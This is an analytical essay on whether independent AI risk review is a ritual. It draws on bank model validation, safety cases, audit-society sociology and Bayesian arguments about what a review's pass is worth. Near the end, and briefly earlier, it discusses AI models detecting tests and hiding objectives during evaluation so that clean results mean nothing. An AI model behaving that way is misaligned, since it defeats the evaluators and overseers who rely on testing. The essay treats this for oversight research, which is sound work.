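# The audit-society critique of AI risk review

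## What model validators and AI risk reviewers do

In AI risk review, people who did not build an AI system examine the developer's argument and evidence that the system's risks are acceptable. The reviewers may work on another team at the same company or for an outside organisation. Companies and regulators increasingly rely on them. Some of the possible harms must not happen even once, such as an AI system giving a small group the means to make a biological weapon.

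According to the audit-society critique, review of this kind produces much confidence but little safety. The critique draws on the work of Michael Power, a British accounting scholar who studied the spread of auditing, and on sociologists' research into organisations that adopt procedures without getting the intended results. The opposing view is that competent, hostile reviewers expose a developer's assumptions and make weak arguments harder to defend, whether or not anyone can later compare the reviewers' verdicts with events.

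Banking is a useful comparison because banks have long had some staff check the quantitative models that other staff build, and the checkers usually find out whether they were right.

### How a bank checks a default model

Three US banking regulators jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026): the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This definition excludes spreadsheet sums and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it.

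A bank might use a model to estimate how likely a borrower is to default within a year. The bank's analysts fit a formula to past loans, and the formula converts the applicant's income, debts and repayment history into a probability, such as 2%. This number goes in a report to the people who approve loans, set interest rates and decide how much capital the bank holds against losses.

Errors in these estimates cost money. The older guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), traces the risk to two sources. The model may be wrong. For example, if analysts fitted the formula only to loans from prosperous years, its probabilities will be too low for a recession. Or the model may be sound but the bank may misuse it, for instance by applying a formula fitted to salaried office workers to self-employed builders.

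A bank cannot leave the checking of a model to the people who built it, because they have a stake in its approval, and the model's users are not much better placed to check it. A lending manager whose bonus grows with the volume of loans will complain about a model that turns away good customers, but is less likely to complain about one that accepts bad ones. The Federal Reserve and OCC also said that users may think a model is safe just because decisions based on it seem to be turning out well. Most models that predict loan defaults look good in a boom, which is when estimates of risk can become more optimistic.

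Model validation is the independent check that a model is sound and fit for its use. It has three parts: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. The regulators kept all three in 2026, though the 2011 text describes them in more detail.

Validators judge the default model's conceptual soundness without waiting to see who defaults. They examine which data the analysts chose, which variables they kept, what they assumed and what evidence they have for those choices. They also compare the design with rival approaches and test how the formula responds to changes in its inputs. If lowering an applicant's income by 1% raises the estimated chance of default from 2% to 9%, the formula is unstable. Validators also try extreme inputs, such as an applicant with debts of fifty times income, to find where the formula stops giving sensible answers.

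Ongoing monitoring starts once the bank puts the model to use. Validators check that the incoming data are still accurate, that nobody has altered the code without approval, and that applicants still resemble the borrowers in the original data. They also review overrides, where loan officers use their own judgement instead of the model's estimate. If the officers keep doing better than the model, it probably needs revision. Validators may also compare the model's estimates with those of a vendor's model. Agreement is evidence in the model's favour, but the regulators warned in 2011 that it can give a bank a "false degree of comfort". Two models fitted to data from the same prosperous years, for example, can agree and both be wrong.

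Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Suppose the bank made 10,000 loans and the model gave each a 2% chance of default within a year. The bank should expect about 200 defaults. If defaults were independent, chance alone would rarely push the count outside roughly 170 to 230, but a recession hits many borrowers at once, so a validator would allow a wider range. If 320 borrowers default in an ordinary year, the model is too optimistic, even if its design looked good. Back-testing is a strict form of this comparison that uses a period the analysts did not use in building the model, because a model can match the data it was built on and still predict poorly.

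The bank can also use default counts to judge its validators. If they approved the model and defaults then ran 60% above the forecast, their approval looks like a mistake, and the bank has the figures to investigate it.

Banks do not always have the data to test a model. A model that forecasts losses over thirty years would take decades to back-test, so the regulators recommended early-warning measures until then, but did not accept them as a substitute for back-testing. The cover letter to the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) advises validators who lack the data for their main tools to pay even more attention to the model's limitations, tell senior managers about them, and restrict the model's use or supplement it with other methods. Validators of default models use this advice as a fallback, but reviewers of catastrophic AI risk normally lack the data.

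### Effective challenge

A validator can go through all these steps and change nothing. Regulators instead want "effective challenge". In their guidance of 17 April 2026 (SR 26-2), the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies define this as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate model risk and bring about appropriate changes, from a model's development through to its monitoring. The experts must know enough to criticise the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. If a validator spots that the default model rests on boom-year loans but nobody acts on the memo, the validator has not provided effective challenge.

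SR 26-2 replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, in which effective challenge depended on "incentives, competence, and influence". The ideas are similar, but the emphasis changed. According to the law firm Orrick in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the older text dealt at length with separate reporting lines, validators' pay and their explicit authority to challenge developers, while the new one ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to where validators sit in the organisation. A bank that ignores the new guidance faces no supervisory criticism for it. The 2011 text also gave a practical sign of influence, which was a pattern of cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use, because of what validators found.

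The new guidance does not cover the systems that matter most to AI risk reviewers. In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions to carry out tasks, because they consider both novel and fast-changing. Other AI models remain in scope, including a machine-learning model that predicts loan defaults. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners issued on 4 November and named after the US government's new official term for AI, partly fills this gap. It suggests that uses with more serious consequences may need stronger controls and more independent validation. The framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), and it covers banks that use AI, not the companies that develop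 it.

### The AI counterpart

AI risk review starts from a document that the developer writes. It may be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from engineering. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), it first took formal shape in British nuclear regulation in 1965, and industries from car making to health care have since adopted it.

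*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three arguments a developer might make. In an inability argument, the developer argues that the system cannot cause the harm. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause the harm but argues that safeguards will prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer also accepts that the system could cause the harm but argues that people can trust it not to.

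An inability argument about biological weapons might rest on tests in which the AI system failed at the hard steps. A reviewer checks the argument's conceptual soundness, much as a model validator would check a model's, by asking whether the testers tried hard enough to get the system to perform well, whether those steps are the ones that hold back real attackers, and whether the system behaved differently because it was being tested.

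Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Aircraft engineers argue that an engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and testing is only one of many steps. The AI safety cases the group surveyed are mostly written after development and rely on the developer's failure to find problems. If that is right, the reviewer of an AI system has a less substantial argument to examine than the reviewer of an engine.

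The document may also be a risk report. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes one every three to six months under its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Each report covers how the models might cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their capabilities and tendencies, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and the reasons for thinking that the benefits justify that risk. Company experts draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and gaps. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate.

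Outside reviewers also examine the company's work, partly because some of the evidence is secret. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. The nonprofit METR (2026), for example, reviewed the section of a Claude risk report on AI systems automating research. Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers who know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, have incentives to be candid, and have no financial interest in the company. They assess whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, and they state where they disagree and what would reduce the risk.

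The expertise and independence required for effective challenge are easy to recognise here. Standing is harder to find, because the company makes the decision and an outside reviewer's influence comes mostly from the freedom to publish criticism. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment, with no well-established organisations or procedures to follow. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report it.

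### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Outcomes analysis works for AI harms that happen often. If a developer predicts that a filter will stop 99% of certain requests, a reviewer can count how many it stops. It fails for catastrophes, because testing the forecast would require data from the very disasters the review is meant to prevent.

That leaves the record of catastrophes that did not happen. The standard formula for the uncertainty around a rate is no help, because it breaks down when the count is zero, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Statisticians use a different calculation. Suppose that each use of an AI system carries the same chance *p* of an incident, independently of every other use. The chance of getting through *n* uses without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now find the value of *p* at which so clean a record would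 be only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the incident rate, because at any higher rate an incident would very probably have happened by now. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication use the rule for samples of more than 30 patients.

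A thousand clean uses therefore still allow an incident rate of about one in 333. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean uses. Popular AI systems do reach such numbers, but more use also creates more opportunities for incidents. After *n* clean uses, the bound still allows for three expected incidents in the next *n*, however large *n* is. A bank could tolerate three more defaults, but the same bound is too weak when the incidents are catastrophes.

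A Bayesian who starts by treating every value of *p* as equally likely gets nearly the same bound, about 3/(*n* + 1). A much lower bound requires reasons for thinking the system safe that do not come from its record. A safety case is meant to supply those reasons, so the conclusion depends mostly on an argument that cannot be tested against so short a record.

Even 3/*n* is too low a bound for real systems, because it requires independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a business statistics textbook, explains. Copies of one AI model share the same flaws, so a trick that defeats the safeguards on one copy will probably defeat them on the rest. Suppose the 1,000 uses are really 50 distinct situations, each repeated 20 times with the same result. Then the effective *n* is 50, and the bound is about 6%.

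A model's uses also differ from one another. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how a model's behaviour varies with its prompts, and how the risk changes when developers train it further, connect it to other software or move it to a new setting. A thousand harmless homework sessions are poor evidence of what the model would do if it controlled a laboratory. Anthropic also says that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, in which case a clean test record might show only how a model behaves when it detects a test.

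AI risk reviewers are as hard to evaluate as the systems they review. Imagine that one in every 1,000 AI systems would cause a catastrophe if released, and that a reviewer approves the next 20 without opening the files. That reviewer has a 98% chance of a record with no catastrophes, so a careful colleague's record would most likely look no better. Rejections are no more informative, because nobody learns whether an unreleased system would have done harm. A bank could hope to tell careless validators from careful ones by counting defaults. Reviewers of catastrophic AI risk have no comparable count, and critics and defenders of AI risk review disagree about how much a review is worth when nobody can grade it.

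## How checking can produce confidence without improvement

Long before anyone reviewed an AI system, sociologists were studying organisations whose work nobody could grade. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why schools, hospitals and government departments keep adding offices, rules and procedures that may do little for the work. Most later research on decoupling starts from their answer, and Michael Power drew on it in his work on auditing.

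### Organisations that live by legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan place organisations on a continuum. At one end are manufacturers that use routine processes to make products their buyers can judge. A carmaker whose cars break down loses customers, so it has to be efficient to survive. At the other end are schools, research units and government bureaucracies, whose methods are ambiguous and whose results are hard to appraise. A court can find a car defective, but legal action, they write, "cannot as easily discredit a high school graduate".

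A school wins support by having what people expect of a proper school, such as certified teachers, a recognised curriculum and the right departments, because it cannot easily win support by pointing to its results. Meyer and Rowan call the beliefs behind these features "myths", meaning rules that people accept as the rational way to do something without checking whether they work. They do not mean that the beliefs are false. An organisation that follows such rules gains legitimacy, meaning that others accept it as properly run. Legitimacy brings money and protects managers when something goes wrong.

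One of their examples resembles the bank models in the previous section. A company may commission econometric analyses that nobody reads, understands or believes. The analyses still make its plans look sound to investors, and if the plans fail, managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. Similarly, a no-smoking sign helps protect a building's owner against a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it.

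General rules do not always fit particular work. A government may prescribe a curriculum that does not suit a teacher's pupils. If the head enforces it strictly, teaching suffers; if the head openly ignores it, the school loses legitimacy. Admitting that the rules do not fit is no better, and promising reform concedes that the present arrangements are wrong. Meyer and Rowan argue that the organisation therefore keeps the rules on paper and lets its staff work as they see fit. Their fourth proposition is that attempts to control activities in these organisations lead to conflict and lost legitimacy, so formal structure becomes separated from the activities it supposedly governs. Managers delegate to professionals without watching them closely, and goals become vague. Hospitals, for example, undertake to treat patients, which is easier to show than curing them, and try to ignore data on cure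 rates.

Such an organisation stays orderly because people inside and outside it assume everyone else is doing the job properly. Meyer and Rowan call this the logic of confidence and good faith. In a school, the head assumes a certified teacher is teaching, the school district assumes the head is managing, and all of them avoid looking too closely or overlook what they happen to see. Their fifth proposition is that the more an organisation takes its structure from myths, the more elaborately it displays confidence, satisfaction and good faith. They deny that this is fraud. People who have publicly committed themselves to an institution also work behind the scenes to keep it running, and a show of trust may be the best way to get that effort from them.

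Inspection threatens this arrangement because an inspector might find something embarrassing, and even a visit that turns up nothing implies that somebody doubted the staff. The sixth proposition is that these organisations try to keep inspection and evaluation to a minimum, whether by their own managers or by outsiders. They cannot avoid it altogether, because modern societies expect it, so they "minimize and ceremonialize" it. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments often cooperate by taking credentials at face value, since a stable relationship with the organisation suits them better than constant checking.

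Meyer and Rowan supported these propositions with illustrations, and they proposed studies that might test them. They took no position on whether loosely controlled organisations serve society well overall, and thought that some might be more effective in the long run because they are run on trust. Their theory therefore explains how confidence can survive without evidence of results, but it does not imply that confidence is misplaced wherever results are hard to measure.

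### Why checking multiplied

In *The Audit Explosion* (1994), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, and then in the book *The Audit Society* (1997), Power described how auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities, environmental management and much of the public sector. This spread appears to contradict Meyer and Rowan's sixth proposition, that organisations keep inspection to a minimum, but Power's explanation can be reconciled with it. Audits could multiply because they had moved away from the work itself, towards a kind of inspection that organisations would accept.

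Power used the phrase "control of control" for auditing that examines an organisation's own checking system and mostly leaves alone the activity the system is meant to check. For example, an inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant keeps its fridge below 5°C can put a thermometer in the fridge, or can ask whether the restaurant has a written temperature policy, a trained person in charge of it and a complete log. The thermometer gives one reading on one afternoon, while a reliable log covers the whole year. Auditors of large companies also have to rely on such systems because nobody could re-examine every transaction. But an inspector who checks only the log would pass a restaurant that invented a tidy set of readings, and would fail one whose fridge was cold but whose log was messy.

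In Power's account, organisations create systems so that auditors have something to audit. They write down procedures, appoint people to oversee them and keep records that an outsider can follow. Power called this making things auditable. Power (2019) returned to the idea in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, where one example is the requirement that British universities report on the social and economic impact of their research. A university cannot report impact until somebody decides what counts as impact and what would prove it. After staff have made those decisions and collected the evidence for years, they come to treat the resulting account as a plain fact about the university. The auditor then seems to be checking something that was there all along, although the prospect of an audit helped to create it.

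Accountants have long worried about an "expectations gap". People who rely on audited accounts expect the auditor to catch fraud and warn of collapse, while auditors undertake to do much less. The usual view is that the gap endangers the profession, because disappointed investors may sue or demand reform. Power thought it also helped auditors, who can charge fees that match the high expectations, and regulators, who can point to a high level of assurance without having to provide it. Neither group needs to deceive anyone to benefit, only to leave the misunderstanding uncorrected. The public gets what Power called "comfort", the reassurance an audit gives whether or not it is warranted.

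In Power's view, large public failures normally expand auditing rather than discredit it. His example is the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which regulators in several countries shut in July 1991 after the discovery of fraud on an enormous scale. Price Waterhouse, one of the world's largest accounting firms, had audited it. The official British inquiry, led by Lord Justice Bingham, reported in 1992, and by 1994 the law required bank auditors to report serious concerns to the regulator, which it had previously only allowed. An auditing failure had thus given auditors a larger role in supervising banks. After a collapse, Power argues, people debate whether the auditor was careless, the managers lied too well or the rules were too weak, and each diagnosis leads to a recommendation for better auditing, while hardly anyone concludes that auditing cannot do the job.

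BCCI only partly fits the pattern. In the spring of 1991 the Bank of England used special legal powers to commission an investigation of the bank by Price Waterhouse, whose report gave the regulators their grounds for closing it. The same accountants who had failed to stop the fraud through ordinary audits exposed it once they had a different client and a narrower question. A duty to report to the regulator is also a sensible response to late warnings. When a failure leads to more auditing, the extra auditing might fix the problem or might be a reflex that fixes nothing, and one has to look at what changed to know which.

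### Untouched work and reshaped work

Power described two ways an audit can fail the organisation being audited. The first is decoupling, an idea he took from Meyer and Rowan, in which the audit leaves the organisation's work unchanged. A hospital might appoint a quality manager who writes the policies, meets the auditors and files their reports, while the doctors treat patients exactly as before. The auditors see a functioning quality system because the quality manager runs one. This arrangement takes little of the doctors' time, but it also does little to make the public safer.

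In the opposite case, which Power called colonisation, staff reshape the work itself to suit the audit. If assessors count publications, academics may split one good paper into three. If inspectors judge a hospital by how long patients wait for a first appointment, managers can shorten that wait by lengthening the wait for the second. Staff have changed what they do and the measured result has improved, so an observer who looked only for evidence that the auditors had influence would call the audit a success.

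In their account of effective challenge, bank regulators treated a record of changes made because of validators' findings as a sign that the validators had influence. Such a record is good evidence against decoupling, but weaker evidence against colonisation, because the changes may not have made the model any better.

In his 2004 briefing *The risk management of everything*, Power distinguished the primary risks that professions, insurers and governments manage for others from the secondary risks they run themselves, such as blame, legal responsibility and financial penalties. He thought that attention was shifting from primary to secondary risks, and that auditors, who hold a legal monopoly over work regarded as essential to managing corporate risk, might be becoming preoccupied with risks to themselves. *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* (Power, Scheytt and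 colleagues, 2009) extended the point to reputation, describing concern for it as a pervasive influence on how organisations run themselves and what they notice.

Avoiding blame and preventing disasters often require the same work, since the best way to avoid blame for a disaster is to prevent it. The two aims conflict when a reviewer suspects a problem that no procedure requires anyone to investigate. Investigating takes time, annoys the client and may find nothing. Ignoring the suspicion is safe for the reviewer as long as the file shows that every required step was completed. A reviewer who mainly fears blame will therefore prefer a long checklist, cautious wording and a narrow scope, each of which can make the report look more thorough.

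### Following the rules and missing the goal

Meyer and Rowan described schools that say one thing and do another. Bromley and Powell (2012) argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that a gap between means and ends has become more common and more consequential than this gap between policy and practice. Demands for accountability and transparency, they argued, have put organisations under growing pressure to do what their policies say. Researchers who looked only at whether organisations followed their policies had therefore missed the rise of the gap between means and ends.

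A fire-safety rule shows the difference. Suppose a factory must hold an evacuation drill every month. If the manager signs the drill register without holding any drills, that is policy–practice decoupling. If the manager holds every drill, but the workers always leave by the front door and the real danger is a blocked back exit, that is means–ends decoupling, because people follow the procedure but it does little to achieve its goal. An inspector who arrives on the day a drill is due can catch the manager who skips them. At the factory that holds its drills, the inspector would see a punctual, well-attended drill and probably leave more confident than before, although the back exit would still be blocked.

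Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling where the relationship between means and ends is opaque. They named three consequences of organisations' continued attempts to monitor and evaluate their activities in these conditions: internal structures become more complex, reform never ends, and monitoring often takes resources that should have gone to the core goals. The last two closely resemble parts of Power's account of auditing. Endless reform resembles his point that audit failures lead to more auditing, and the diversion of resources resembles colonisation.

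Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, explained what makes the field of voluntary sustainability standards opaque. These standards are the schemes behind labels such as Fairtrade. A shopper cannot tell from the coffee whether the people who picked it earned a decent wage, so they have to rely on the label. The facts are hard to establish even for experts. Poverty and soil loss have many interacting causes. Farming practices vary from place to place, sometimes for good local reasons and sometimes not. Most farms are also far from anyone who might check them.

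These conditions make cheating easy and honest compliance difficult. A farmer may want the higher price without the cost of meeting the standard, or may not know what it requires. Wijen argues that the people who run a standard must therefore write concrete, uniform rules, attach strong rewards and penalties to them, and teach everybody the same "best practices". Independent inspectors help, though Wijen notes that they often lack expertise, arrive when expected, or have conflicts of interest. If all this works, farmers do what the standard requires, which closes the gap between policy and practice.

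But rules that are easy to enforce may not suit the problem. Many standards ban child labour outright, which an inspector can check without arguing about what the rule means. According to critics of Fairtrade whom Wijen quotes, many small farmers said that enforcing the ban could cut a family's income and with it the children's chances of going to school. The same critics said that Fairtrade's insistence on cooperatives, which was meant to give small farmers more bargaining power, had in places worsened exploitation by the traditional cocoa bosses. Fixed quotas for fish stocks can go wrong because fish migrate. Uniform rules also stop people who know the local conditions from trying something better.

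Wijen describes a trade-off in opaque fields. Measures that make people comply more strictly can widen the gap between what they do and what the rules were for, while looser rules give cheats more room. Wijen accepts that an organisation can have both problems at once, but argues that reducing one may worsen the other.

The argument is plausible, but the support for it is thin. Wijen's paper is theoretical and uses sustainability standards as an illustration. The farmers described a risk to family incomes, not a measured fall in school attendance, and people have obvious reasons to complain about a rule that costs them money. Studies of the standards' effects disagree, with some finding benefits, some modest benefits, and others none or even harm. Wijen suggests that opacity may explain the disagreement, but it might equally be that some standards are good and others are bad. More recent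 work on corporate responsibility, such as *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), still urges researchers to shift from studying whether companies carry out their programmes to studying how the programmes affect society and the environment.

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) asked whether this is still the same theory in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, a commentary on Wijen's paper. Meyer and Rowan explained the gap between rules and work by the organisation's need for acceptance. A useless procedure needs no such explanation, because everyone involved may be wrong about what works. This considerably broadens the critic's charge against review. Reviewers could be honest, independent and diligent, have no interest in appearances, and still carry out a procedure that has little to do with the danger.

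Wijen thinks the trade-off can be reduced but not removed. Standard setters could drop rules whose side effects defeat the standard's purpose. In a very poor region, for example, they might limit children's hours and tasks and make employers provide schooling, instead of banning child labour. They could select and train members who share the standard's goals and so need fewer rules. Or they could keep a few principles for everybody and adapt the rest to local conditions. All of these options leave more to judgement, so they need inspectors who can tell a good local reason from an excuse. Such inspectors are harder to find than people who can complete a checklist, but Wijen's argument does not rule them out, and the trade-off is weaker wherever they exist. It is also weaker in transparent fields such as athletics, which needs few rules and where strict drug testing does not interfere with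 fair competition.

### The people who want better audits

Power's thesis became popular well beyond accounting, especially among people who were being audited. *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007) argues that it left out everyone else. Power says the expectations gap suits both sides, by which he means auditors and "regulatory publics", roughly the bodies that supervise banks and markets. That excludes employees, creditors and small investors, who lose money when audits are bad and might have cut their losses if an auditor had warned them in time. They have good reason to want better audits, but Power portrays them as too anxious or too ignorant to ask for them.

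Some historical evidence supports Maltby. The cotton companies of mid-nineteenth-century Oldham, near Manchester, had many shareholders with one vote each. These shareholders appointed some of their own number as amateur auditors and relied heavily on the audited accounts, which local newspapers printed. By the end of the century large investors had bought them out, and the new owners preferred financial controls and inside knowledge. The small shareholders had controlled the audits and used them, and audit mattered less once they lost control of the companies.

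Maltby also points out that charities, pressure groups and trade unions regularly demand environmental and social audits, and that companies regularly resist them. This is hard to explain if audits only ever produce comfort, since companies should then welcome them. In 1997 an Ernst & Young audit that Nike had paid for disclosed lethal dangers to workers at a factory in Vietnam. The case shows that an audit can produce a result its sponsor did not want, though one case cannot show that such audits usually work.

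Another complaint is that Power counts too many things as audits. He wrote that what audits "really" are matters less than how people use the idea, which allowed him to treat company audits, medical audits and quality audits as one phenomenon. Maltby mocks this by adding a gym's audit of its customers' muscles to the list. If everything called an audit counts as one, the spread of a fashionable word looks like the spread of a practice, and evidence that one kind of audit is weak seems to discredit other kinds that are strong.

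Maltby suggests that the thesis really expresses educated professionals' anger at being held accountable. This may partly explain why academics and doctors liked the book so much. But it has no bearing on whether the book is right, because people with a motive to complain about audits are sometimes right that the audits are bad.

Empirical studies have challenged the audit-society thesis more than its readers have. Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey looked for the audit society in British health care, policing and schools in 2000 and reported that "mess" better described what they found. A muddle of audits, inspections and reviews does little to recommend checking, but it also lacks the single logic that Power saw spreading through society. Christopher Hood and colleagues later studied public management in eight countries. According to Maltby, they concluded that the role of audit had declined rather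 than increased dramatically, and they called the thesis "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable".

Selecting on the dependent variable means choosing cases because they show the outcome one wants to explain. Suppose a researcher collects twenty hospitals where audits have demoralised the staff and distorted the work. The researcher may describe all twenty accurately and still not know whether they are typical, because the sample excludes hospitals where audits were harmless or useful. Maltby quotes a 2003 paper in which Power said that the challenge was to focus research on evidence of "negative consequences", and researchers who do so will find them whether or not they are typical.

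Power has conceded much of this. In *The Audit Society: Second Thoughts* (2000), he accepted that the thesis went beyond its evidence. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, takes up three criticisms of the thesis: its focus on Britain, its tendency to sample on the dependent variable, and its lack of a mechanism to explain why the effects of auditing persist. He responds with a model of the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an auditor trace a reported figure back to its origin. In the 2019 version of the model, people who repeatedly produce such trails become disposed to extend them to new areas, even when they know that the resulting accounts distort the work. The model offers a candidate for the missing mechanism, but it cannot supply the comparison cases needed to fix the sampling problem.

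More importantly, Power now says in the same paper that auditing is not inherently pathological and can add value, because a goal that nobody records is easy to neglect. One of his examples, from the accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood, is the cost of caring for a patient. This was an idea in health economics until accountants started to calculate it, and only then could a hospital act on it. On this view, an organisation has to weigh the benefits of making a goal visible against the risk of distorting it. This position is much milder than the one Power is famous for, and most defenders of auditing could accept it.

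### Whether the theory can be tested

A harder objection is that nothing could count against the thesis. In a 1994 essay quoted by Maltby, Power wrote that the success or failure of an audit is "never a public fact". If so, nobody can show that audits work or that they fail. The theory also seems able to explain any observation. It can describe an audit that changes nothing as decoupled from the work, and one that changes a great deal as having colonised it. It can attribute a decline in auditing after a scandal to the public seeing through it, and growth to the public wanting reassurance. A critic who reasons this way would reach the same verdict whatever the facts were, which is what the critique accuses auditors of doing.

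Power's claim is too strong as it stands. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed publicly after failing to detect the fraud at the energy company Enron. A weaker version is more defensible. Spectacular failures sometimes come to light, but the quality of ordinary audits mostly does not, because an audit of a sound company and a careless audit of a lucky one produce the same clean report. Catastrophic AI risk is the extreme case, because even the spectacular failures that could expose poor review must be prevented.

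Some of the thesis's claims are easier to test than others. Researchers can check whether auditing has grown by counting, as Hood and colleagues did. They can also test by experiment whether a review raises confidence. In 1977, Meyer and Rowan proposed testing whether banks lend more to companies whose plans include econometric projections. Researchers could give loan officers identical plans, with projections attached to half of them at random. Any difference in the loans would measure the confidence that the projections produce.

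The central claim is that a review can be a ritual, meaning that its verdict would be much the same whether or not the thing under review were sound. Suppose that 90 of every 100 factories are safe. One inspector approves 95% of the safe factories and 95% of the unsafe ones. On average, 95 factories pass and 85.5 of those are safe. That is 90%, the same share as before the inspection, so approval provides no information about safety. A second inspector also approves 95% of the safe factories but only 30% of the unsafe ones. On average, 88.5 factories pass and 85.5 of those are safe, so an approved factory has about a 97% chance of being safe.

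The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem:

odds of safety after approval = odds before × P(approve | safe) / P(approve | unsafe)

The fraction is 1 for the first inspector and a little over 3 for the second. A member of the public who becomes 97% confident on seeing a certificate is right to do so if the second inspector issued it. If the first inspector issued it, the extra seven percentage points are false assurance. The two certificates may look identical, and the first inspector's report may well be longer.

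Estimating that fraction requires knowing which factories are unsafe. Waiting for them to burn down would reveal this, but that isn't an option for catastrophic risks. A researcher can instead send a second, more thorough team to a sample of the same factories and compare its findings with the inspector's, or plant known faults and count how many the inspector catches. Neither method needs a disaster, so the thesis can be tested even though audit success is invisible in daily life. But someone has to take the trouble to run the experiment, and the organisations concerned have to allow it. Meyer and Rowan's sixth proposition predicts that many of them will not.

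An inspector who catches every planted fault may still miss a danger that nobody has imagined, because people can only plant faults they can think of. The second team has the same weakness if it shares the first team's assumptions. Means–ends decoupling is therefore harder to detect than carelessness, because an entire profession can agree on a procedure and be wrong about what it achieves. Still, a reviewer who approved flawed cases far less often than sound ones would not be performing a ritual in the sense that matters here, even if many audits in Britain in the 1990s were pointless.

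## The argument that AI risk review is a ritual

An inspector who approves safe and unsafe factories equally often is performing a ritual, and some critics think AI risk reviewers come close to doing the same. The charge goes by several names. "Audit washing" means using an audit to lend credibility to an inadequate system, and "safety washing" is the same complaint about safety claims. In "proxy compliance", a developer meets the requirements that others can see and does too little about the harm itself. Put together, the argument runs:

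1. Nobody can score an AI risk review against outcomes, because the outcomes that matter most are catastrophes that must not happen.
2. Reviewers therefore examine documents and procedures.
3. Developers learn to produce documents that pass.
4. Developers, reviewers and governments all gain from a pass.
5. So confidence rises more than safety does.

The conclusion does not quite follow. A developer who learns that reviewers reject arguments based on weak tests may start running better ones, so that the documents that pass deserve to. Confidence grows faster than safety only if people treat a pass as stronger evidence than it is, which is an easy mistake to make when unsound arguments pass nearly as often as sound ones.

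### What a pass is worth

Suppose that a safety argument has an 80% chance of being sound before anyone reviews it, and that a reviewer passes 95% of sound arguments. If the reviewer also passes 90% of unsound ones, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an argument which passed is sound:

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.76 / 0.94 ≈ 81%

The pass has raised the chance that the argument is sound by about one percentage point. If a stricter reviewer passes only 30% of unsound arguments, the 0.18 in the denominator falls to 0.06, and the chance rises to about 93%. Rejections also become more informative. An argument that the lenient reviewer rejects has a 67% chance of being sound, compared with 22% for one that the stricter reviewer rejects.

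Any confidence beyond what a pass warrants is empty comfort. If ministers and customers become 93% confident after the lenient reviewer's pass, 12 of those percentage points are unwarranted. This can happen without anyone lowering a standard. A reviewer might start out passing 30% of unsound arguments, but developers study the rejections, learn which tests reviewers like, and after a few years get 90% of unsound arguments through. The checklist and the certificate still look the same. A pass now supports only 81% confidence, but people who remember the early years are still 93% confident when they see one.

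The calculation takes the initial 80% as given, so it leaves out one way a review might help. Developers who expect a review may prepare better arguments, or discover a dangerous flaw while writing one. The prospect of review might then have raised the figure from, say, 60% to 80% before the review began. A critic has to show that this effect is small as well.

### Whether reviewers can see the danger

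The first premise holds for rare catastrophes in any field, including nuclear power, but AI adds a difficulty with tests, the usual substitute for outcomes. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. If the hiding is perfect, a clean result is equally likely whether or not the model has such an objective, so it provides no information, however hard the testers try. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim, even a true one, "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the step from what testers observed to what the developer asserts.

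One study of 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks compared the model access that each one's evidence requires with the access outside evaluators usually have. Of the seven it examined most closely, evaluators lacked the access needed for at least one claim in each. The comparison takes some judgement and reflects voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, before Anthropic began to place outside evaluators inside the company.

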